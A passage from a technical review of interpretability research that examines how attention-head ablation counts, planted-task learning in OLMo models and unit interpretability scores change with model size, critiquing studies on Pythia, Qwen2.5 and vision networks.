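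It is hard to call 135 of 144 heads a circuit. If a model still recalls more than a fifth of its facts with most of its attention gone, either the MLPs do much of the recall or the ranking failed to put the important heads first. It may also matter little which heads are removed when so many are missing. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes ablating a set of 443 heads, out of 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B, that seemed to work together on induction. Ablating a control set from the same layers that shared half its heads with the first set removed 90.5% of the model's induction ability. The drop from 135 heads to 36 or 50 is therefore weak evidence of how mechanisms change with size, and the comparison between the two larger models is more useful.

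### Splitting the fall from 36 heads to 4

On their own facts, the count falls by 32 heads between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. This change is the size effect, plus the large model's task-set effect, minus the small model's:

$$\underbrace{4-36}_{-32} \;=\; \underbrace{(93-50)}_{+43} \;+\; \underbrace{(4-93)}_{-89} \;-\; \underbrace{(36-50)}_{-14}$$

On the same facts, the larger model needs 43 more ablations than the smaller one. Switching from the shared facts to each model's own facts lowers the count by 89 in the larger model and by 14 in the smaller one. In the larger model, the choice of facts therefore changes the count about twice as much as model size does, in the opposite direction.

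The large Pythia model looks complicated on the easy shared facts and simple once the harder facts are added. This is the opposite of the usual worry about fixed tasks, which is that easy items make a large model look simpler than it is. Someone who ran only the capability-matched comparison would conclude that recall in Pythia gets far more concentrated with size, but the fixed-task comparison gives 135, 50 and 93, which isn't a steady trend in either direction.

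The size effect depends on counting heads instead of measuring them as a share of all heads. Measured as a share, the shared-set figure falls from 13% to 9% between the two larger models, a size effect of about −4 percentage points, and both designs then show recall getting more concentrated. One reason to use the share is that a bigger network may tolerate more damage of any sort. If so, it will need more ablations even if its mechanism for recall is no more spread out. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers from eight language models or swapped neighbouring ones, and found that models with more layers were more robust. But the share also falls whenever a model gains heads that have nothing to do with the task.

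The two counts for Pythia-6.9B also raise a question about the ranking. Ablating four heads breaks 80% of the model's own set, which includes the 84 shared facts. If the model recalls 200 facts, for example, at most 40 can survive, so at least 44 of the shared facts must break. Four heads would then do more than half the damage that took 93 heads in the shared-set test. One could check this by ablating those four heads and testing the model on the shared facts alone. If recall collapsed, the figure of 93 would result from the order in which the heads were removed.

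### Harder facts and thinner margins

The count on Pythia-6.9B's own facts may be low because the model only just gets the harder facts right, though Venkatesh did not test this explanation. If the right answer's logit is only slightly higher than its closest rival's, almost any damage to the model can put the rival ahead. A count of four would then show that the answers are fragile, not that four heads contain a clean mechanism for recalling them.

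The number of heads that must be ablated to lose 80% of the facts can depend strongly on the facts' margins. Suppose that ablating the top $k$ heads lowers every margin by $D(k)$, and that fact $i$, with margin $m_i$, is lost once $D(k) > m_i$. Suppose also that each of the first four heads lowers the margin by 0.2 and each later head lowers it by 0.01. If the 80th percentile of the margins is 0.75, four ablations are enough. If it is 1.6, it takes 85. Roughly doubling the margins multiplies the count by 21, even though both sets of facts use the same heads in the same model.

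Venkatesh reports figures that bear on this, including an average "logit gap" that appears to be the margin or something close to it:

| Model and facts | Average logit gap | Layer of the top head | Top head's score | Heads to ablate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, own | 1.006 | 12 | 0.903 | 36 |
| Pythia-1.4B, shared | 1.202 | 23 | 0.552 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B, own | 0.647 | 4 | 0.655 | 4 |
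| Pythia-6.9B, shared | 1.098 | 16 | 0.827 | 93 |

On each model's own facts, the gap is smaller than on the shared facts, by 16% in the 1.4B model, where the head count falls by 14, and by 41% in the 6.9B model, where it falls by 89. If the top head's score is the drop in the gap when that head is ablated, which is how Venkatesh scores heads on indirect object identification, then ablating one head in Pythia-6.9B removes the whole average gap on the model's own facts. Ablating the top head on the shared facts reduces the gap by more (0.827 against 0.655), but the gap there is larger to begin with.

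Margins can't fully explain how many ablations a model needs. On the shared facts, the 6.9B model has a slightly smaller margin than the 1.4B model but needs almost twice as many ablations. In both models, the most important head also differs between the two sets of facts. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that the shape of the circuit depends on how difficult the facts are. That may well be right, since a model could recall obscure facts through different heads from famous ones. Four rows of averages aren't enough to tell how much of the 89-head drop comes from thin margins and how much from a different mechanism.

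Some fairly simple experiments could distinguish these explanations. One is to pick facts from the larger model's own set whose margins match those of the shared facts, then repeat the count. Another is to keep the four heads and ablate the others. The model should still get many of the facts right if those four heads perform the recall, but should fail if they are only the first part of it to break.

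A finer measure than accuracy would also help. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, points out that near 100% accuracy a model can become much less confident without changing any of its answers. This matters for Venkatesh's recall test, where every model starts at 100%. The verdict can also depend on how damage is measured. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), ablating nine early heads in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters raised the loss by only 0.05 but sharply lowered the logit of the right token, a 25-fold difference between the two measures. Counting the heads needed to remove, say, 80% of the margin would at least not depend on when the answers flip.

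### One head in every Qwen model

For the Qwen2.5 models, every recall count in Venkatesh's table is 1. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter model is as easy to break as the 0.5-billion-parameter one, whichever facts are used. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia doesn't.

In ordinary multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. To generate text, a model has to keep the keys and values for all earlier tokens in memory and load them again for each new token, which is slow. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so there is less to load. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *GQA* purely to save time. In a large translation and summarisation model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, and the average quality score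 fell from 47.2 to 47.1.

Venkatesh argues that sharing keys and values forces computation through fewer channels, so circuits end up in one or two heads. This is plausible, but sharing also changes what counts as a head. Venkatesh notes that ablating one key-value head disables every query head that shares it. According to the models' published configurations, that is seven query heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B, and six in the 1.5B model. One ablation in Qwen therefore removes about as much as six or seven in Pythia. That is far fewer than the 93 heads Pythia-6.9B needs on shared facts, but more than the four it needs on its own facts. So in the capability-matched comparison at the largest size, Pythia is the more concentrated model when counted in query heads.

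The lists of important heads for indirect object identification suggest the same problem:

| Model | Where the five most important heads are |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | One each in layers 1, 3, 7, 8 and 11 |
| Pythia-1.4B | One each in layers 0, 10, 12, 15 and 23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | One each in layers 16, 23, 24, 25 and 27 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | All in layer 23, heads 0 to 4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All in layer 0, heads 6 to 10 |
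| Qwen2.5-7B | All in layer 0, heads 1 to 5 |

In each Qwen model, all five heads belong to a single group that shares its keys and values. This would happen if ablating any one of them disabled the same shared unit, in which case the list contains one unit five times. The contrast with Pythia's scattered heads is probably real, but smaller than it looks in the table.

The paper also gives two different results for the smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the text, it needs eight ablations before recall collapses, but in the table it needs one. This matters because Venkatesh claims in the abstract that recall in Qwen goes through a "discrete phase transition", a sudden collapse to a single bottleneck above a certain size. If the correct count is eight, something changes between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but if it is one, all three models have the same count and there is no transition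 in recall. The most important heads for indirect object identification do move from the last layer in the 0.5B model to the first layer in the larger two, so the smallest model may still be different in some way. But three sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

### Damage to the whole model

Venkatesh's study gives all six models indirect object identification and induction as fixed tasks, and the results follow the same pattern as those for recall. On indirect object identification, ablation damage is scattered across many layers in Pythia but concentrated in the first layer (layer 0) in the two larger Qwen models.

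The first layer is an odd place to find the mechanism for choosing a name, because a head there can only read the encoded input. It could detect that "John" appears twice, like the duplicate-token heads that Tigges and colleagues found in larger Pythia models. But it can't use that information to steer a later choice between two names, which in Pythia is done by heads in much later layers. A first-layer head can supply something that every later layer depends on, and ablating such a head would harm nearly any task, including recalling that the currency of Japan is the yen.

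Other work gives some reason to worry about this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when layers were deleted one at a time, only the first was crucial for performance, and the loss of any other was nearly imperceptible. Huang found something similar for individual heads in GPT-2 Small. Of the five heads whose ablation most hurt a simple copying task, three were in layer 0. Ablating all five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on new examples, against 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But ablating them also hurt arithmetic, which doesn't involve copying, and in a larger rerun the extra harm to copying was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

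The problem extends beyond first layers and small models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Ablating a task's own circuit did more harm than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. But for circuits found with edge attribution patching, it reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, likewise found that in one model of about 1 billion parameters, ablating the heads that attend to the previous token did the most damage on three of four quite different tasks.

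Random controls like those Li and Subramani used are not enough to rule out that the head is one every task depends on, because ablating such a head would do more damage than ablating a random one on any task. A better test for Qwen is to ablate the single head and check whether the model can still do something unrelated, such as complete an ordinary sentence. If it can't, the count of one head shows where the model is vulnerable but is very little evidence about how it recalls facts.

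This objection applies less to the induction results. One of Venkatesh's induction tests scores each head by how strongly it shows the induction attention pattern on a sequence of random repeated tokens. The test involves no ablation, so general damage can't produce a high score. Pythia-160M has one dominant induction head, in layer 8, and the larger Pythia models have more high-scoring heads, spread more widely. Qwen2.5-7B has noticeably fewer high-scoring heads than Pythia-6.9B, and they are mostly in the middle layers. The concentration in Qwen is therefore probably a real difference between the families, at least for this mechanism, though a high attention score doesn't show how much the model relies on the head.

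### Grouped-query attention or the Qwen family

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data and training methods as well as in attention. Because the comparison includes only one model family for each type of attention, any of these differences could explain the results.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, studied factual recall in 17 models, including several Llama models that, like Qwen, use grouped-query attention. Using activation patching on one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, they found that early attention layers mattered most in Qwen, while early MLPs mattered most in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the type of attention can't explain this pattern by itself, and neither can the number of heads, the MLP width or the vocabulary size. However, blocking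 early attention clearly hurt recall in Llama-3.2-3B.

This is evidence against the idea that grouped-query attention always shifts recall into attention heads, but it isn't a direct test of Venkatesh's count. Choe and colleagues worked with whole layers, and a model could store its facts mainly in MLPs while a few heads carry them to the end of the sentence. They found that the contribution of attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B was concentrated in one early layer. Yet when they restored the model's internal state, keeping the most concentrated attention layers corrupted reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers. That is hard to reconcile with recall depending on a single head, although the two interventions differ and Choe and colleagues think this test doesn't fully suppress attention.

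Induction can also depend on only a few heads in a model without grouped-query attention. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating two heads was enough to reduce OLMo 1B, which uses ordinary multi-head attention, to its floor on synthetic induction, while a similar Pythia model depended on six or more. Pythia may therefore be unusual in spreading induction over so many heads. The evidence is thin, because OLMo 1B got only 1% of the items right before ablation, and a competence gate would have excluded it.

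Nobody seems to have replicated Venkatesh's comparison of the two sets of facts, in these model families or in others. Even the plain ablation counts are worth replicating, since small choices in the code can change which heads look important. Huang compared two ways of ablating a head in GPT-2 Small, one of them a natural mistake found in existing code, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

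Converting Pythia-6.9B to grouped-query attention would test this explanation. Ainslie and colleagues converted existing models by averaging the keys and values within each group and then continuing training for about 5% of the original amount, so the data, the size and nearly all of the training would stay the same. If the count on the 84 shared facts then fell from 93 to a handful, and stayed low when measured in query heads, the attention mechanism would be the likely cause of the difference between the families. If the count stayed near 93, the difference would have to come from something else.

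## Planted tasks of known frequency in OLMo models

Only the largest Chinchilla model could match answers to letters, and Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the ability appeared only at that size because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text. Checking this requires knowing how often the task appears in the training data, which is hard to measure for natural tasks because the same task can be worded in many ways. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, avoided the problem by inventing tasks and mixing them into ordinary text at frequencies they chose, to find out why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones don't. They didn't measure circuit sizes, but their answer matters for any comparison that uses large-only tasks because it explains how a task becomes large-only.

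### An earlier theory of skills

An older theory linked a model's size to the rarity of what it can do. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that models learn in indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a simple algorithm, and learn the most frequently used quanta first. If the $k$-th quantum is used with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then a model that has learned the first $n$ quanta has an avoidable loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Michaud and colleagues also assumed that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times larger learns about ten times as many.

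The theory explains how average loss can fall smoothly as models grow even though particular abilities appear suddenly, since an average over many small jumps looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, which networks learned roughly in order of frequency as they grew. The evidence from Pythia was less clear. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues tentatively attributed this to several quanta helping to predict the same token. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts well how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

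If the theory were literally true, a larger model would contain the smaller model's quanta plus some new ones, and the old quanta would be no larger. A fixed-task comparison should then find circuits of about the same size in every model. But the circuits that Tigges and colleagues found for easy tasks in Pythia were larger in larger models.

### Features ranked by utility

Huang and colleagues start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

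$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. More data shrinks only the last term, so a small model can't get below $L_0 + A/N^{\alpha}$ however much data it trains on. Suppose the last two terms are equal for a large model and $\alpha$ is 0.46, the value Huang and colleagues give for Chinchilla. Then a model less than about a quarter of the large model's size could never match its loss. They call this argument phenomenological, since the formula may not hold with unlimited data. The argument also doesn't show which tasks the small model would fail.

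To find that out, they analysed a simple linear network that learns many tasks at once. Each task's answer depends on its own features, which here are directions in the input. Feature $j$ of task $k$ has a weight $\lambda_{k,j}$, which measures how much of the answer depends on it. The network has to compress its input into $N$ numbers, shared by all the tasks, before it can answer anything, and this $N$ is its width. Its loss on a task is the sum of the weights of the features it dropped. The total loss adds up the losses on all tasks, each multiplied by the task's frequency $\pi_k$. Keeping a feature therefore reduces the total loss by

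$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. A network with room for $N$ features does best by keeping the $N$ with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

Take an invented mixture in which one task makes up 85% of the data and another 15%, and the weights in both are $1/j^2$ (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on). The utilities are:

| Feature | Common task | Rare task |
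|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.006 |

A network of width 2 keeps the two largest, 0.850 and 0.213, which both belong to the common task. The rare task's first feature comes third, so a network needs a width of 3 to learn anything about it. At width 6, the network keeps four features of the common task and two of the rare one. Adding up the weights of the features it keeps shows how much of each task it captures:

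| Width | Common task: features kept | Share captured | Rare task: features kept | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 76% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 87% | 2 | 76% |
| 10 | 7 | 92% | 3 | 83% |

If the narrow network trained on the rare task alone, it would keep the task's two best features and capture 76% of it. It fails to learn the rare task alongside the common one because the common task uses up its capacity. A complex task, meaning one whose weights fall off slowly, can lose out in the same way, because its signal is spread over many features of modest weight.

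Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the observed losses closely matched the predicted ones. When they trained some networks for a million steps, ten times longer than usual, the tasks that hadn't fitted stayed unlearned. They also ran versions in which a task needed anywhere from 2 to 12 features to cover 90% of its signal. Frequency alone then no longer predicted what the networks learned first, but utility still did. But the rarest task in those runs was always the most complex, so they don't show the effect of complexity at a fixed frequency.

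The rule that a network of width $N$ keeps $N$ features probably doesn't carry over to real language models. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that these models use superposition to represent many more features than their width, and that the overlap between features adds to their loss. Utility might still decide which features a model represents well, but the number of those features wouldn't equal the width.

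### Forgetting between sightings

The utility rule describes the best possible network, which training has to reach in small steps. Each step uses the gradient to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss on one batch of examples. Most batches contain little or nothing of a rare task, so whatever the network learned from the last examples of that task has to persist through many steps of training on other data.

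Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single neuron and two tasks that pull it in different directions. A step on the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards that task, and each step on the common task turns it back. If $\theta_0$ is the neuron's small alignment with the rare task, then after $G$ steps on the common task it is about

$$\theta_G \approx (1-2\eta)^G\,\theta_0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With a learning rate of 0.01, 67% of the alignment is left after 20 steps and 13% after 100. A neuron that meets the rare task once every 100 steps almost starts from scratch each time. When they added a second neuron, each neuron specialised in one task.

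Extra width also helps because common tasks produce weaker gradients once the network has learned them. Their combined gradient has size at most $2\sqrt{\lambda_1 \delta}$, where $\lambda_1$ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features and $\delta$ is the frequency-weighted part of those tasks that the network hasn't captured. If $\delta$ falls by a factor of 100, this limit falls by a factor of 10. A wide network can learn nearly all of the common tasks, so their gradients become weak and overwrite less of what it has learned about rare ones.

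To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put enough examples into one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task after each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept more of it and built on it.

### Two invented tasks in ordinary text

They then moved to language models, using the architecture and training code of OLMo, a family of open models. The names of the five models only roughly match their sizes:

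| Name | Parameters | Width | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 20M | 28.8 million | 192 | 16 | 8 |
| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 16 | 16 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 2,048 | 16 | 16 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 4,096 | 16 | 32 |

The four larger models have the same number of layers, so they differ mainly in width. They trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with the invented examples placed at the start of some passages.

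Huang and colleagues created the tasks by picking 100 random tokens and assigning each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Every example has three tokens. In the comparison task, the third token indicates whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's, with an arbitrary word such as "pony" standing for true. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and the models trained on only half. Memorising that half doesn't help much with the other half, so good test accuracy means a model has learned something about the hidden numbers.

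The planted frequencies ranged from $7.8\times10^{-3}$ to $2.4\times10^{-8}$ per token. At the lowest frequency, one example appears in every ten batches, so a run of 210 billion tokens contains about 5,000 examples, and each training example appears roughly once.

The larger models learned the rarer versions much better than the smaller ones did. In modular addition, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies went from memorising examples to applying the general rule, a delayed change known as grokking. Models ended with a higher loss on the comparison task when Huang and colleagues planted its examples in bunches, up to 100 once every 100 batches, than when they planted one in every batch.

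The effect of model size depended on how often the task appeared in training. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of every size followed roughly the same curve of task loss against loss on general text, so larger models only learned faster. With one example per batch, the smaller models' task loss levelled off one model at a time while the larger models kept improving. Models of all sizes can therefore learn a task at one frequency when only the larger ones learn it at a tenth of that frequency.

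The gradients behaved as the theory predicts. For the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the task's direction, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (same direction). The overlap averaged 0.10 in the 20M model, with large swings from batch to batch, and almost exactly zero in the 1B model. Ordinary text therefore kept disturbing the neurons the small model needed for the task.

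The weakest point is the claim that no amount of data would help a small model. Its evidence comes from the simple network and the loss formula. The language models trained for only about 50,000 steps, whereas the Olmo 7B model that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied started matching answers to letters after step 80,000. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine larger language models or ones trained for much longer. They also chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns anyway, so much rarer or more common tasks might behave differently. They present their account as part of an explanation, alongside what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses data.

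### Finding a feature and understanding it

Huang and colleagues also looked for the tasks' features inside the models. For the comparison task, they used distributed alignment search, which tries to find a small part of a model's internal state that carries a particular variable. They ran a model on one pair of tokens, overwrote the candidate part with its value from another pair, and checked whether the answer changed as if one of the hidden numbers had changed. A single direction in the first layer passed this test 96% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the order of the tokens.

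They ran this search only on a model that had clearly learned the task, and used simpler measures to compare models of different sizes. For the comparison task, they tested how well linear regression could recover the order of the tokens from the 50 directions along which the model's internal states vary most. For addition, they counted Fourier modes, which are waves over the numbers 0 to 99 that a network can combine to do addition that wraps around at 100. Both measures were generally higher in larger models and in models that saw the task more often.

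These results don't show that larger models represent a given task more cleanly. The comparison includes small models that never learned the tasks, and a competence gate would have excluded them. Both measures closely followed test accuracy, so a low score may mean only that the model can't do the task. The Fourier count also sums modes over all layers, and the smallest model has half as many layers as the others.

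Finding these features is also easier than understanding a natural task, because the researchers planted the tasks and knew what to look for. Earlier work had shown that small networks add with Fourier modes. Nobody knows in advance what to look for in the unfamiliar abilities of a large model. Huang and colleagues also treat more modes as better learning, but if interpretability is measured by the number of parts, more modes mean a larger mechanism to explain.

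### What the rule implies for circuit size

The utility rule suggests why circuits for easy tasks might grow with model size, though Huang and colleagues don't draw this inference. In the example with two tasks, the common task takes up two features at width 2, four at width 6 and seven at width 10. The extra features are progressively less useful, but a wide network has room for them. The common task's share of the network still falls, from 100% at width 2 to about 70% at width 10.

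The fit with Pythia is imperfect because the extra heads there seem to have the same roles as the others. In the toy network, a second copy of a feature would waste space, so the rule predicts a more detailed mechanism without duplicates. Duplicate heads may have a different cause that the toy network leaves out, such as noise or the way attention divides up its work.

The rule also suggests that a model may use few features on a task at the edge of its ability. At width 6, the network keeps four features of the common task and two of the rare one. Suppose a network passes the competence gate if it captures 75% of a task. The narrow network's own set is then the common task, and the wider network's own set is both tasks. The average number of features per task rises from 2 in the narrow network to 3 in the wider one, which combines a size effect of 2 on the common task with a task-set effect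 of −1 in the wider network. In Venkatesh's Pythia-6.9B, adding the harder facts lowered the number of heads far more sharply, so the toy network can explain at most part of that drop.

The rare task has fewer features partly because the network has learned it less well. A small circuit may therefore indicate partial learning, which is easy to mistake for a simple mechanism.

The number of features a circuit needs also depends on the standard it has to meet. If it must keep 80% of what the full network captures, as in the study by Tigges and colleagues, the common task takes one feature at width 2 and two at width 6. Under a fixed standard, such as capturing 75% of the task, the task takes two features at both widths.

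### Rare tasks and difficult tasks

Under the utility rule, a task can be large-only because it is rare, complex, or both. Suppose one task makes up 1% of the data and depends on a single feature of weight 1, while another makes up 10% and depends on ten features of weight 0.1. Every feature has a utility of 0.01, so networks become able to learn both tasks at about the same width. A study's large-only circuit would then look simple, with one feature, or complicated, with ten, depending on which task the study used.

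The OLMo results make Lieberum and colleagues' guess about multiple-choice questions more plausible, because they show that rarity can keep a small model from learning a task. They don't show that this happened in Chinchilla, whose training data Huang and colleagues didn't examine.

According to the abstract of *Why Larger Models Learn More*, only the larger OLMo models learned the "infrequent and complex" tasks. But Huang and colleagues varied only frequency in the language-model experiments, explaining that the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. Still, their settings hint that the tasks differ in difficulty. To compare features across model sizes, they used a frequency of $2.4\times10^{-6}$ for the comparison task and $7.8\times10^{-3}$ for modular addition, which is about 3,000 times higher. The two tasks have the same format and number of examples, so addition probably needs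 much more exposure because it is harder to learn, though the experiments don't measure how much more.

With natural tasks, it is harder to tell why a larger model is needed. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) covers nine kinds of comparison in OLMo-2 and concentrates on the 32-billion-parameter model, because the smaller models, especially the 1B and 7B, didn't reliably learn them in the first stage of training. Comparison itself doesn't require a larger model, since models with 4 billion parameters or fewer can learn to compare hidden numbers, but the natural tasks may involve rarer facts or more steps. A model can also get some comparisons right without comparing anything, since early in training the 32B model's answers mostly followed how often the entities appear in text.

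Frequency may also matter less when one skill builds on another. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), earlier research has established that models learn simpler functions before more complex ones and that skills may depend on each other. A frequent task could therefore appear late because the skills it needs appear late. Neither the quantization model nor the utility rule allows for this, since both treat the units a model learns as independent. Michaud and colleagues list this assumption among their theory's limitations.

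Planted tasks let researchers measure the size effect on a task that only large models would otherwise learn. With one comparison example per batch, the smaller models fall behind, but with ten they follow the same path as the larger ones. A researcher could plant the task often enough for every size to learn it, apply the competence gate, and compare the circuits. Huang and colleagues trained suitable models but didn't make this comparison. Frequency could also affect the comparison, because a model that sees a task more often may use more features for it, and its circuit might then differ from the one a large model develops when the task is rare. Planting the task at two frequencies in the large model would show how big that difference is.

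## Measurements that sample units or concepts instead of tasks

The comparisons so far all began with a choice of tasks, which affected their conclusions. Researchers can try to avoid this choice by studying a network's units or the concepts it represents. One method is to pick units at random and test whether people can tell what each one responds to. Another is to list concepts and measure how well networks of different sizes represent them. A study using the first method found that larger vision networks were no easier to interpret than smaller ones, while a study using the second found that language models built to use named concepts improved with scale on every interpretability measure.

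### Judging units from example images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) studied nine networks that classify images. They range in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, but two learned from 400 million images from the web. The study tested individual units, which are single neurons or, in convolutional networks, single channels that respond to the same pattern anywhere in an image.

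In each trial, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Between the two sets are two new images, one from each extreme, and the participant must pick the one that activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers from about 30 people.

For each network, the researchers chose 84 units, each time drawing a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured later layers, which usually have more units. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and used the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

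People got about 80% of the trials right for every network when the examples were photographs. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and neither more parameters nor more training images raised scores. People scored lower on the two newest designs, ViT and ConvNeXt, than on GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. People did worse with synthetic images generated to activate the unit, and those scores tended to be lower for networks with higher classification accuracy.

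Zimmermann and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of 10 percentage points, the smallest they thought would matter in practice, so the finding of no scaling effect does not rule out smaller ones. An average that stays the same across models can also hide changes that cancel out. In the two networks trained on web images, later layers scored better than earlier ones, but this pattern was much weaker in networks with the same architectures trained only on ImageNet.

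The researchers sampled at random but still chose which layers to draw from. In GoogLeNet, they drew only from the last layers of each block, following earlier work, while in most of the other networks they also drew from normalisation layers, which rescale activations. If normalisation layers are harder to interpret, this difference favours GoogLeNet.

### Automated versions of the test

The human trials cost about $12,000, according to *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this into a score they could compute for every unit of a network. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of example images $E$. The new images are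 $q^+$, which activates the unit strongly, and $q^-$, which doesn't, and the example sets are $E^+$ and $E^-$. The estimated chance of a right answer is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

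It reproduces the human results well. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units, close to the 0.82 that the noise in the human answers allows. The researchers also used it to pick the units it rated easiest and hardest in two networks, and new participants found the units rated easiest much easier than those rated hardest.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet came first, this time with all its units counted except those in the first and last layers, so its good result in 2023 probably didn't depend on which layers the researchers sampled, although normalisation layers did tend to score lower than convolutional ones. More accurate networks were less interpretable, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, which Olah found easier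 to read than AlexNet. These scores fall as accuracy rises, whereas on Olah's curve interpretability should keep rising beyond InceptionV1 until networks reach roughly human performance.

By contrast, units in relatively wide layers scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Extra width was also associated with smaller circuits in the weight-sparse models. This may be why parameter count alone predicts little, since a network can gain parameters through width, depth or a different design.

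Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a network of fixed size, and scored the interpretability of its units after every pass through the training images. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then fell as accuracy kept rising. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, and later replaces them with detectors for things that are harder to recognise. If that is right, the fall reflects a change in what the units represent, which is closer to a task-set effect than a size effect.

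A single score can't show this directly, because a unit can be hard to read for several reasons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separates two of them by measuring how clear the common theme of a component's example images is and whether the images have several distinct themes. Superposition should mainly affect the second measure.

### A flaw in the original trial

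In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that the 2023 trial doesn't have the same chance level for every network. They repeated the trial on two of the networks, but replaced the images that most activate each unit with images from the middle of its activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have scored 50%, but scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, because they could still use the images that activate the unit least to rule out one of the answers.

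In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above chance and ResNet-50 is 23, so the ranking reverses. Subtracting the whole baseline may overcorrect, since knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is part of understanding it. But the reversal shows that differences of a few points between networks in the 2023 study mean very little. The automated score copies the same trial, so it may have the same problem.

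Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the networks' activations into features, each supposed to stand for one concept. In one task, participants saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in words. The researchers used the same 559 ImageNet images for every network and tested the three features that mattered most to the network's prediction on each image. The test therefore still depends on a fixed task, because it leaves out features that matter only for something other than classifying those images.

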